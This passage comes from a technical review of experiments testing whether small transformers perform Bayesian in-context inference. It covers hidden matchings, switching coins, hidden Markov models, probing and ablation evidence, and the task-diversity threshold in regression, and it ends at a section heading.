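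If a network outputs a single number, researchers usually measure squared error, which depends only on the average of the forecast. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which the average loses most of the information. A learner has to infer two coefficients from one data point, which shows roughly that they add up to 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak at one half for each coefficient. Under a prior that makes most coefficients close to zero, the posterior has two peaks, where one coefficient is about 1 and the other about 0, but the average is still one half for each. Both learners therefore forecast an average difference of zero between the coefficients, even though the most likely differences are near zero under the first prior and near 1 or −1 under the second. The squared error between their average forecasts is zero, so detecting the disagreement requires a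 measure that compares the full forecasts, such as the KL divergence.

Two posteriors can differ greatly even when the KL divergence between their next-step forecasts is small. For example, one learner's prior might cover only coins that land heads 80% or 20% of the time, while another's covers every bias equally. Before any toss, both learners forecast heads with a probability of 50%. After one heads, they forecast 68% and 67%, a divergence of less than a thousandth of a bit, although their beliefs about the coin are very different. Their forecasts differ clearly only after longer runs, such as ten heads in a row.

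Aswadi and colleagues propose a way to recover the posterior from forecasts alone. They have the network continue a sequence many times by sampling from its own forecasts, and record the proportion of heads in each long continuation. After a single head, about four-fifths of the continuations from a perfect two-coin network would settle near 80% heads and the rest near 20%. Those from a network trained on all biases would spread over the whole range. They tested the method on a transformer trained on all biases, with a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, and the distribution of proportions closely matched the exact posterior. The method requires the network's forecasts to stay accurate over long stretches of its own output, so a poor match could come from accumulated errors.

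### A hidden matching of 20 symbols

In December 2025, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra published a test with too many possible tasks for a network to memorize. Each task is a hidden bijection, or one-to-one matching, between 20 input symbols and 20 output symbols. The network sees some inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for another input. All 20! possible matchings, about 2.4 quintillion, are equally likely.

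The first pair leaves 19! matchings, a twentieth of the total. By symmetry, each unused output is correct for a new input in an equal share of the remaining matchings, so the exact forecast divides the probability equally among the unused outputs and gives zero to the used ones.

| Pairs seen | Matchings left | Outputs left | Entropy of the exact forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 | 4.32 bits |
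| 1 | 19! ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 19 | 4.25 bits |
| 10 | 10! = 3,628,800 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The entropy of the forecast falls slowly at first. The first pair lowers it by only 0.07 bits, and the only drop of a full bit comes at the end, when two possible outputs become one. The uncertainty about the whole matching falls much faster in the early steps. It starts at log₂(20!), or 61.1 bits, and the first pair removes 4.3 of them. Almost all of that information is about the input just revealed, and little of it helps predict the output for the next one.

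The test also shows what training contributes. A learner that did not know the matchings were one-to-one would have to consider all 20²⁰ ways of assigning outputs to inputs. Seeing one pair would tell it nothing about the other inputs, so its loss would be 4.32 bits on each new input, or 86.4 bits over all 20. For a learner that knows the rule, the total is 61.1 bits. If a network's entropy falls along the exact curve, training has taught it that outputs do not repeat. This result would fit the training-time exclusion reading, but, as with "second bit", only tasks that break the rule could show whether training excluded repeated outputs or just made them improbable.

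Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.67 million weights for 150,000 steps, using 64 new matchings per step, so it saw at most 9.6 million matchings, or about four in every trillion possible matchings. On 2,000 matchings held back for testing, the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

They wrongly describe this error as smaller than the numerical noise of single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic. Near 4.32, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so the error is some 6,000 times larger than the spacing. The error is small, but it comes from the network rather than from the computer's arithmetic. The average could also hide a larger error at one position. A network that was perfect at 19 positions and wrong by 0.06 bits at the twentieth would have the same average.

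For this reason, comparing the predictions directly gives stronger evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found a KL divergence below 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) and a total variation distance below 3% at every position. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any set of outcomes. Since the exact posterior gives used outputs zero probability, the network gave them less than 3% in total. The KL figure suggests that they received no more than about 1%. The network therefore came close to excluding them, but these figures show that it may not have done so completely.

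The KL figure has a technical problem. Agarwal and colleagues write the divergence with the two forecasts in the opposite order from the formula above. In that order, the divergence is infinite if the network gives any probability to a used output, because the exact posterior gives that output zero. A transformer's output layer normally leaves some probability on every symbol, so they presumably replaced the exact zeros with small positive numbers or computed the divergence in the usual order.

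They also plotted the entropy for eight individual sequences to check that the average was not misleading. In each, the entropy dropped as new pairs appeared, and it fell almost to zero when an input reappeared after the network had seen its partner. Eight sequences is a small sample, but together with the divergences at each position, these plots make it unlikely that cancelling errors explain the result.

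The comparison with other designs was less clear-cut than the main result. In a separate set of runs, the transformer had an entropy error of 0.007 bits, an LSTM 0.009 and Mamba 0.010. Mamba is a state-space model that compresses earlier symbols into a fixed-size memory, and each new symbol influences how that memory changes. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network with neither attention nor recurrence, had an error of 1.85 bits, even though it received the whole sequence at once and had almost the same number of weights.

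The gap was smaller when the unknowns were continuous. On linear regression with a normal prior, a transformer with 857,000 weights had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits) from the exact forecast. The multilayer perceptron's divergence was 0.22 nats (about 0.32 bits).

### A checklist makes the same forecasts

Success on this test does not show that a network can handle 20! hypotheses, because a network can produce the exact forecasts without representing any matching. For new inputs, it can keep a checklist of the 20 outputs, marking each one that has already appeared. It assigns zero probability to the marked outputs and divides the probability equally among the others. For a repeated input, it only has to look up the earlier pair. The checklist has about a million possible states, compared with 2.4 quintillion matchings.

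Agarwal and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this objection. They explain that the LSTM succeeds because the set of outputs seen so far is a sufficient statistic of fixed size, which the LSTM can keep in its memory. The same LSTM failed at another of their tasks, in which a network is given a list of cue-target pairs and must then recall the target for one cue. It was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the transformer was always right and Mamba was right 97.8% of the time. A network that cannot look up a stored pair can therefore do about as well as a transformer on the matching test.

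When Agarwal and colleagues say that two to four "hypotheses" remain at late positions, they are counting outputs. Four remaining outputs still allow 24 matchings. The network demonstrably rules out outputs, but it is a further claim that it rules out the matchings behind them.

The difficulty would remain with a larger or better-designed matching task. The method needs an exact posterior predictive, and for a family this large, researchers can compute one only by using a shortcut that avoids going through the hypotheses one at a time. For coins the shortcut is a pair of counts, and for matchings it is the symmetry between unused outputs. A network could learn the same shortcut, so such tests need to be combined with evidence from inside the network, which Agarwal and colleagues also sought.

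The test rules out some cruder explanations. A network that copied labels from earlier inputs would favor used outputs, the opposite of the right answer. A network that had learned only how often each output occurs in training would always give each one a probability of 5%. Whatever the transformer computes, it uses all the pairs seen so far and applies a constraint that holds in every training task.

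### Evidence that goes out of date

In the matching task, an output that the network has ruled out for new inputs stays ruled out for the rest of the sequence. But the process behind many real sequences can change. Suppose someone is tossing one of the two coins from before, with an 80% or 20% chance of heads, and after each toss has a 10% chance of secretly swapping it for the other. After one heads, the weight on the 80% coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The possible swap then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the forecast for the next toss is 64% heads, rather than the 68% it would be without swaps.

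The difference grows on longer runs. Without swaps, ten heads in a row make the odds more than a million to one in favor of the 80% coin, and it takes ten tails to bring them back to even. With swaps, the weight on the 80% coin levels off at about 0.87, and two tails are enough to make the 20% coin more probable. A learner that had permanently discarded the 20% coin could not follow the change. The number of heads minus the number of tails is also no longer a sufficient statistic, because recent tosses matter more than old ones.

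*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on a harder version of this problem. Each sequence contained 256 binary digits, divided into segments at hidden points. Each segment had a newly drawn bias, so after a switch the network had to notice the change and then estimate the new bias. A sequence of this length can be divided into segments in 2²⁵⁵ ways, and the exact prediction averages over the possible divisions as well as the possible biases.

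Computing the exact forecast is feasible only for certain priors over the switching points. One, called PTW, gives the sequence a 50% chance of a switch at its midpoint. If there is a switch, each half has a 50% chance of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on. Another, LIN, allows switches at any point and makes a switch less likely the longer the current segment has lasted. For both priors, algorithms can reuse enough of the calculation to produce the exact forecast with a reasonable amount of computation.

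Genewein and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on each prior, with ten random starting points per design. They measured each network's average excess loss, relative to a forecaster given the current bias, on 10,000 new sequences. The difference between a network's average and the exact predictor's estimates the KL divergence. On the PTW prior, the best run of every design came close to the exact predictor, though the plain recurrent network's error was slightly larger. On the LIN prior, every run of every design matched the exact predictor almost exactly. The networks had therefore learned to give weight again to discredited possibilities, at roughly the rate each prior implies.

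Agarwal and colleagues studied a related problem with hidden Markov models. These models have a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The two swapped coins are a hidden Markov model with two states, while this study used five. Over 20 steps, five states allow about 95 trillion different paths. The exact method, the forward algorithm, tracks only five numbers, the current weights of the states. At each step it multiplies every weight by the probability that the state gives to the new symbol, rescales the results, and redistributes them according to the probabilities of moving between states.

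Here the shortcut itself keeps a weight for every candidate state, so this task is more relevant than the matching task to the idea of reweighting hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters for 100,000 steps on sequences of length 20, drawing new models for every batch. Its average entropy error within that length was 0.000075 bits. Renumbering the hidden states, which changes only their labels, left the error the same.

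The ranking of designs changed on this task. In the runs that compared them, Mamba had an average error of 0.024 bits, the transformer 0.049, the multilayer perceptron 0.40 and the LSTM 0.41. The LSTM's failure fits the explanation that it can add up evidence but did not learn to adjust old evidence for changes of state. Mamba's lead over the transformer is less informative, because the transformer in this comparison had an error about 650 times that of the other transformer, although both had about 2.7 million weights. Details of the set-up evidently affected the error by far more than the factor of two between Mamba and the transformer.

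Sequences longer than those in training are a stricter test, because a network that has learned the forward algorithm should keep applying it beyond the training length. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their more accurate transformer on longer sequences, its average error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. If these averages include the first 20 positions, where the error was negligible, the later positions must have had average errors of about 0.04 and 0.05 bits. These are hundreds of times the error within the training length, but still much lower than the multilayer perceptron's 0.40 bits.

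Agarwal and colleagues emphasize that the error grew smoothly, with no jump at position 20, and conclude that the network had learned a recursive procedure that works at any position. The smooth growth is good evidence against a separate solution for each of the 20 positions. It is weaker evidence for recursion, because old observations soon stop mattering in many hidden Markov models. With the swapped coins, the effect of a toss on the forecast shrinks by a fifth with each further step, even without observing the new tosses, so about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. A predictor that used only the most recent symbols would be nearly as accurate as the forward algorithm, and its error would also show no jump at position 20. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found such a predictor in a small transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model. The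 transformer's predictions closely matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Their network had an easier task because the hidden Markov model never changed, so the finding shows that a predictor using only recent symbols is a realistic alternative, but not that Agarwal and colleagues' transformer used one.

A network's accuracy within the training length is a poor guide to its accuracy beyond it. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version of their transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at length 20, but 0.56 at length 30 and 1.79 at length 50. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) compares a transformer with a state-space model, both trained on sequences of length 30 from 10,000 random systems. The two performed similarly up to that length. On sequences of length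 50 from new systems, the transformer's error rose clearly after step 30, while the state-space model's stayed fairly stable.

In the experiments with hidden switches, performance also worsened when Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols and ran them on sequences of up to 4,096. The LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences. Part of the decline occurred because the longer sequences came from a different prior. Under the PTW prior, the most likely switching point is the middle of the sequence, which is position 128 in a sequence of 256 and position 256 in one of 512. Even an exact predictor that kept the old prior would have lost accuracy.

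### Posteriors without a formula

For most statistical models used in practice, no one can compute the exact posterior, so the best available standard is another approximation. One exception is a linear physical system with normally distributed noise in both its motion and its measurements. The Kalman filter, a classical algorithm, computes the exact posterior for such a system's hidden state. Akram and Vikalo (2026), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, found that a transformer's predictions closely matched those of the Kalman filter. For nonlinear systems, they compared the transformer with the extended Kalman filter and the particle filter, and its performance came close to theirs. Both methods are approximate, so the nonlinear comparison shows that the transformer is competitive with them, but not how far its predictions are from the exact posterior.

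Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) used a transformer to estimate the full posterior for common statistical models. These included generalized linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes such as yes or no, and models that explain data by a few hidden factors. The transformer takes a dataset as input and guides a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually transforms random noise into samples from a complicated distribution. The output is a set of possible parameter values rather than a forecast of the next observation. For comparison, they sampled from the same posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but well-tested method that explores the posterior step by step.

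The result is two sets of samples, and there is no formula for the KL divergence between them. Reuter and colleagues compared the sets in three ways. They trained a classifier to tell the sets apart, where an accuracy of 50% means it found no difference. They computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the samples. They also computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples in one set would have to move to form the other.

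These measures differ in their sensitivity to different kinds of error. Suppose a network gets the center of a normally distributed posterior right but makes its spread 10% too small, so it is consistently overconfident. Even the best possible classifier would identify whether a sample came from the network or the exact posterior only about 52.5% of the time, which is easy to mistake for chance in a small test. The Wasserstein distance would be a tenth of the true standard deviation. This would reflect the error directly, but a reader would need to know the parameter's scale to judge whether the error was large.

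By these measures, the transformer's samples were similar in quality to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But the sampler also makes errors, such as missing a separate region of the posterior because it never happens to move there. A network that correctly included that region would then score worse than one that left it out. Reuter and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is limited in how many parameters it can handle and in how reliable it is when real data differ from the simulated training data.

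## Checking whether the network computes an elimination inside

A network whose forecasts match the exact posterior could compute them in several different ways. A small regression problem illustrates three. Each task has a hidden slope w drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is y = wx plus normal noise with variance 1. A learner sees two examples, both with x = 1, whose labels are 2 and 1.

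One learner could keep a long list of candidate slopes, weight each by its prior and its fit to the labels, and take the average, which is 1. Another could keep only two running totals, the sum of xy (here 3) and the sum of x² (here 2). Dividing the first total by one more than the second also gives 1. A third could start from a slope of 0 and adjust it step by step to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on large slopes. With a suitable step size, its slope goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. All three end up predicting 2 for the input x = 2, but only the first has candidate slopes to eliminate.

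To tell such computations apart, researchers have to look at the numbers a network computes while making a forecast. If they can read information from these numbers, the information is there, but the network may never use it. To test whether the forecast depends on the numbers, they have to change them and see whether the forecast changes.

### Translating one machine's states into another's

Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from theoretical computer science that treats both the recurrent network and the exact Bayesian predictor as state machines. One machine simulates another if a map can translate the other's states into its own so that the outputs agree and the states still correspond after every further input. If each machine can simulate the other, their computations are equivalent.

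With trained networks, the match can only be approximate. Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact predictor the same 500 episodes. They reduced the network's memory, 64 numbers in the forecasting tasks, to the two to four directions in which it varied most, and trained a second small network to translate between the two sets of states. On 500 new episodes, they measured the error in the translated states. They also computed the receiving machine's output from each translated state and compared it with the original machine's output.

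Translating from the network to the exact predictor worked well by both measures. In the opposite direction, the outputs sometimes disagreed. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more information than it needs. If its memory includes the order of the tosses, a single state of the exact predictor corresponds to several of the network's, and a map can pick only one of them. The method may also have contributed, because it filled in only the main directions of the network's memory and set the rest to their averages.

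The score for states was a poor guide, because untrained networks with random weights often scored about as well as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a random recurrent network tends to send every input history to a different memory state. A flexible translator can then recover the full history from that state and do the counting that the network has not done.

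An untrained network can't pass the output test so easily, since its own forecasts are wrong. But if the translation into the exact predictor's states is accurate, that test only compares the network's forecasts with the exact ones, a comparison the researchers had already made. Testing the other direction, where the network forecasts from a memory state supplied by the translator, is more informative, and the results were mixed. Even complete success would have favored counting over elimination, because the exact predictor in these tasks keeps totals, not a list of hypotheses.

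### Inside the matching network

Agarwal and colleagues examined the six-layer transformer that had learned to predict hidden matchings of 20 symbols. In their account, the first layer sets up a "hypothesis frame", the middle layers eliminate hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise.

A transformer's residual stream is a list of numbers that the network carries at each position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In attention, each position produces a query, compares it with the keys of earlier positions, and takes the most information from those whose keys match best. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

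The causal evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling part of the trained network and measuring how much worse it performs. Disabling any one layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. Disabling one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than disabling any other head, while many later heads were partly redundant.

The forecasts depend on that head, but the ablation doesn't show what the head does. A network that kept a checklist of used outputs would also need to identify which symbols were outputs, and disabling the head that did so would ruin its forecasts. Some of the damage may occur because the later layers were never trained on such input. Ablation can also understate a part's role. If one circuit memorizes training tasks and another generalizes, disabling either one may have little effect on the forecasts.

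The rest of the evidence is correlational, and some of it is weak. Agarwal and colleagues report that the first-layer keys for different input symbols are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052 compared with 0.082 for random vectors. But random directions in the network's 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the keys are hardly closer to perpendicular than chance would make them. The keys also represent the 20 input symbols rather than matchings.

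Attention spread over many keys in the first layer and narrowed to a few by the last. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these few keys as the hypotheses still possible. They did not test whether altering this pattern would change the forecasts. The LSTM and Mamba, which have no attention, made nearly the same forecasts, so the task can't require narrowing attention.

The claim that the feed-forward layers do most of the updating is based on probes, which are simple predictors trained to read some quantity from a network's activity. Agarwal and colleagues trained linear probes to read the exact entropy from the residual stream before each block of the network, then applied the same probes after the block. The feed-forward layers changed the probes' error most. However, the explanation of this result contradicts itself, first treating a negative change as an improvement and later treating a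 positive change as one.

Entropy is also a poor target for a probe on this task. For a new input, the exact entropy depends only on how many pairs came before, and the transformer receives the position of every symbol. A probe could therefore get the entropy right from position alone, even if the network had learned nothing about which outputs remained. The same objection applies to their finding that attention outputs come to lie along a smooth curve ordered by entropy, although that curve formed late in training, as the forecasts for late positions improved.

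### Learned likelihood-ratio tests

In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari trained two-layer transformers on problems with infinitely many hypotheses. The network receives 32 labeled points in 16 dimensions and must assign a new point x to one of two groups. The best decision depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of x's probabilities under the two groups.

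In one task, the groups have equal spread and their centers are k + μ and k − μ, with a new shift k and a new direction μ each time. The logarithm of the ratio is

2μ · (x − k),

so only the point's position along the line between the centers matters. In the other task, both groups have their center at zero but differ in spread, and the ratio depends on the point's squared distance from zero. The possible parameters form a continuum, so no network could check them one by one, but a network that estimates the two centers or the two spreads has all it needs.

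On the spread task, the network was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an oracle given the true parameters. On the task with different centers, the network was right 78.3% of the time and the oracle 84.6%. Most of this second gap arises because the oracle is given k and μ, whereas the network has to estimate them, about 32 numbers in all, from 32 points. Even the best possible classifier would be right only about 79% of the time with so few points. Chaudhry and Gadkari instead take the gap as a sign that the network only approximates the test.

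Another result does show that the network approximates the subtraction. When Chaudhry and Gadkari made the typical shift three times as large as in training, accuracy fell to about 65%. A network that subtracted its estimate of k exactly would have stayed accurate for a shift of any size.

To see where the decision forms, they decoded the activity of the intermediate layers as if it were the final output. For groups with different centers, a partial answer appeared early, and some first-layer heads already pushed strongly toward the decision. For groups with different spreads, the answer appeared only at the end. They suggest that the heads' outputs combine like votes in the first case, while in the second the early layers compute something like the squared distance. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The decoding can also miss information that early layers hold in another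 form.

Their ablations do not establish whether the network computes an elimination, because they trained each altered network from scratch. When they froze the query and key weights at random values, the resulting network did no better than chance. Training evidently has to adjust those weights, but this result does not show what the weights do in the finished network.

### Beliefs in the residual stream

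A more direct approach is to look for the posterior in the network's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states. The exact predictor's probabilities for the three states add up to one, so each combination is a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to estimate these probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the estimates reproduced the fractal.

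A regression with 64 input variables might find such a pattern by accident, but one fitted on 20% of the data did about as well on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fractal collapse to the center of the triangle.

The network also kept distinctions that were not needed for its next forecast. In another process, each pair of random bits is followed by a third bit that is 1 if the two differ. An observer of this process can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states followed distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the activity of all layers to find these beliefs, because the last layer alone had lost some of the distinctions.

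These beliefs are the closest thing so far to an internal list of weighted candidates. However, each transformer learned a single process, so the candidates were just the few hidden states of that process. Agarwal and colleagues went further by drawing a new five-state model for every sequence. The final activity of their Mamba network fell into five clusters according to which state was most probable, but a linear probe explained only 40% of the variation in entropy.

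The usual way to reach these beliefs is to update them one symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer's attention instead starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. The corrections shrink exponentially with distance.

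The two coins with a 10% chance of a swap show why adding separate corrections isn't enough. Suppose the last two tosses were heads. The latest alone would raise the probability of the 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.30. The earlier one alone would raise it to 0.74, a correction of 0.24. Adding both corrections to 0.5 gives 1.04, which can't be a probability. The exact answer is 0.92, so the sum has to be adjusted. In the transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the activity after attention formed a different fractal from the exact one, which appeared only after the feed-forward layer. The network didn't go through the states and discard some at either stage.

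Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, found a similar division of labor in a task where a walker takes random steps on a grid and must arrive at one of two endpoints after 20 steps. A Bayesian observer would treat the endpoints as two hypotheses and weigh them against each other, for which the walker's position and the time are a sufficient statistic. After the first attention block, the transformer's activity encoded position and time in nearly the same form as in a network trained with only one endpoint. The second endpoint mattered mainly in the later layers, which turned position and time into a forecast. Recurrent networks reached the same loss without a separate stage of this kind.

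With several unknowns, a network can exclude many combinations without representing them individually. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five independent three-state processes into single symbols. A joint belief about all five processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or ten in total. The transformers' activity settled into about ten dimensions, and larger models with room for all 242 gave similar results. If each of the five beliefs ruled out one of its three states, only 32 of the 243 combinations would remain possible, and the network would have excluded the other 211 by adjusting ten numbers.

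### Changing a belief to see whether the forecast follows

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether a transformer uses the beliefs that a probe can read. Their sequences came from two interacting processes, and the network kept its beliefs about each in a separate part of the residual stream. They replaced the belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. If the network's forecast followed Bayes' rule, it would move to the exact forecast for the new pair of beliefs. It moved about 98% of the way, and blends of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate forecasts. This is strong causal evidence that the network uses its beliefs about these two processes, but the intervention did not steer forecasts effectively for every process they tried.

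*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) traces a whole calculation in networks with only 4,051 weights. Each example contains, in random order, a "parent" symbol that is plus or minus and two "child" symbols that each match the parent with a fixed probability. If that probability is 80%, one plus child makes the odds 4 to 1 that the parent is plus. Two plus children make the odds 16 to 1, and two children that disagree leave them even.

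After attention, the networks stored only the direction of the evidence (plus, minus or neither). Attention had roughly averaged the children's contributions, and the average of two equal contributions is no larger than either one. The number of children affected the forecast at the final normalization, which divides the network's activity by its overall size. That size was smaller after two children than after one, so the same stored direction produced a more confident forecast.

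When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activity along this direction, the forecasts for the parent and the unseen child shifted together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. They had also left out of training the case where a network had to infer the parent from both children in a particular set of symbols. The networks still combined the evidence in that case, but their confidence rose too little when the two children agreed. The calculation works like a running count, expressed as a sign times a number, and the error in the untrained case was in the number.

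### Gradient descent in the forward pass

The main rival account treats in-context learning as optimization. In this account, the network fits a model to the examples by gradient descent as it processes them, like the learner whose slope went from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. The fitted slope exists in the network's activity, not in its weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the main results. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues gave constructions and experiments in which transformers emulate gradient descent and ridge regression on linear problems. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained transformers approximate gradient descent and can learn to correct for curvature. Ahn and colleagues showed that the optimal transformer in their setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, and that each further attention layer can perform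 another. Preconditioning rescales the step to suit the problem. In the slope problem, for example, doubling the step size is enough to reach 1 in a single step.

This account conflicts with the idea of an internal list but can be consistent with Bayes' rule. With a normal prior, ridge regression gives the Bayesian average, and gradient descent with the same penalty converges to it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses noiseless regression problems with 20 unknown coefficients, for which ordinary least squares is the optimal estimator. A network that ran enough gradient descent steps on the squared error would make Bayesian forecasts by optimization.

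The forecasts do differ if the network takes too few steps or the prior has another shape. After three steps, the learner in the slope problem is at 0.875, while the exact answer is 1. If training had instead used only the slopes 0 and 2, equally often, the Bayesian average for the same two examples would be 1.76, but descent with the old penalty would still approach 1. A network that gave 1.76 would have to be doing something other than this descent. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) concludes that depth and feed-forward layers let transformers implement a much richer class of algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent or copying. We can therefore infer little about how a network handles matchings or hidden states from evidence that it uses gradient descent in linear regression.

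### No list to search

Nothing inside these small networks looks like the skipping of hypotheses that the saved-search reading requires. A network that stores a walker's position, or the sign and number of its observations, never lists the hypotheses. If a network instead stores a probability for each hidden state, every new symbol can change all the probabilities, including those near zero.

"Pruning" may then accurately describe the outputs but not the computation. In the matching task, a single pair rules out 95% of the matchings, but a checklist would record this by marking one output as used.

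Agarwal and colleagues' experiments do not establish that their transformer keeps such a checklist, but an intervention could test whether it does. Researchers would find the activity that records a certain output as used, erase that record, and check the network's predictions for several new inputs. If the output regained an equal share of the probability for every input, the network would be relying on a shared checklist.

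These studies are also biased towards finding compact summaries, because researchers mostly chose tasks with a shortcut to the exact solution. Without a shortcut, a network might have to track candidates separately, and the saved-search reading remains largely untested on such tasks.

Training-time exclusion is unaffected, since it concerns the learned prior, and a network that only counts has one too.

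## Finding out which prior the network has learned

Two learners that both follow Bayes' rule can make different forecasts if they start from different priors. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins that land heads 80% or 20% of the time and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1, then gave both the same tosses of 80% and 20% coins. Over 256 forecasts, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits.

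The training coins in that experiment left little doubt about the prior, but training tasks often leave more doubt because they are a finite sample from a wider set. A network trained on a thousand regression problems could treat them as the only possible problems or as examples of a larger family. The same ambiguity arose for Daniel C's learner, because two codes fitted its ten tasks equally well. Training-time exclusion occurs when a network treats its training tasks as the only possible ones, rather than as examples.

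### A memorizing and a generalizing predictor

To find out which prior a network has learned, researchers train it only on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a broad distribution, then compare it with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole distribution. They test the network on new tasks from the distribution, where the two predictors disagree most, and see which predictor it matches.

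Linear regression is the usual example. Each task is a list of coefficients w, and each label is y = w·x plus normal noise with variance σ². Let Eᵢ be the sum of the squared errors that training task i makes on the examples so far. If all training tasks are equally common, the memorizing predictor estimates the coefficients as

w_mem = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²).

This is in-context exclusion written as a formula, since each training task loses weight as its errors mount. If the broad distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 for each coefficient, the generalizing predictor's estimate is

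w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression.

Suppose there is one coefficient, the noise has variance 1, and training used only the slopes 0 and 2. The new task has a slope of 1.2, every input is 1, and the first 20 labels average exactly 1.2. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 24/21, or 1.14. For the memorizing predictor, the odds in favor of slope 2 are e⁸, about 3,000 to 1, so its estimate is 1.999. With more examples, ridge regression's estimate approaches 1.2, while the memorizing predictor's approaches 2. The memorizing predictor can't learn a slope of 1.2 because that slope isn't among its hypotheses, just as a learner with only four two-bit rules can't learn "second bit" when that rule isn't one of the four.

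### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, with eight coefficients, a noise variance of 0.25 and up to 16 examples per sequence. They trained each transformer on about 128 million sequences and varied the number of distinct tasks used to generate them, which they called task diversity.

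With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor. It was close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its error on new tasks fell well below the memorizing predictor's and approached ridge regression's.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task while keeping the tasks the same. With roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra practice made the network more specialized, as one would expect, and its forecasts moved away from ridge regression. With about 33,000 tasks or more, the forecasts moved closer to ridge regression instead. The change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, a point they called the task-diversity threshold.

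Even 2¹⁵ training tasks don't cover the space densely enough to make the two predictors agree. By a rough calculation, the nearest training task is still about 0.9 away from a typical new one, so using the training task's coefficients would give a squared error of about 0.8, more than three times the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. With 2¹⁵ training tasks, the network did as well there as ridge regression, and the memorizing predictor did not.

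Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the result either. A network that could not store thousands of tasks precisely might behave as if each were a group of similar tasks. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that does this by replacing each training task with a normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this predictor at moderate task diversity.

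They described the network's behavior past the threshold as non-Bayesian, meaning that it departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training distribution. That predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so by generalizing, the network had a slightly higher training loss than the minimum. The theorem about log loss and its counterpart for squared error still hold, because they describe the minimum and this training did not reach it.

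The threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the number of coefficients went from 8 to 32, roughly in proportion, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also lowered the threshold but made the forecasts less accurate.

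### A weighted average of two predictors

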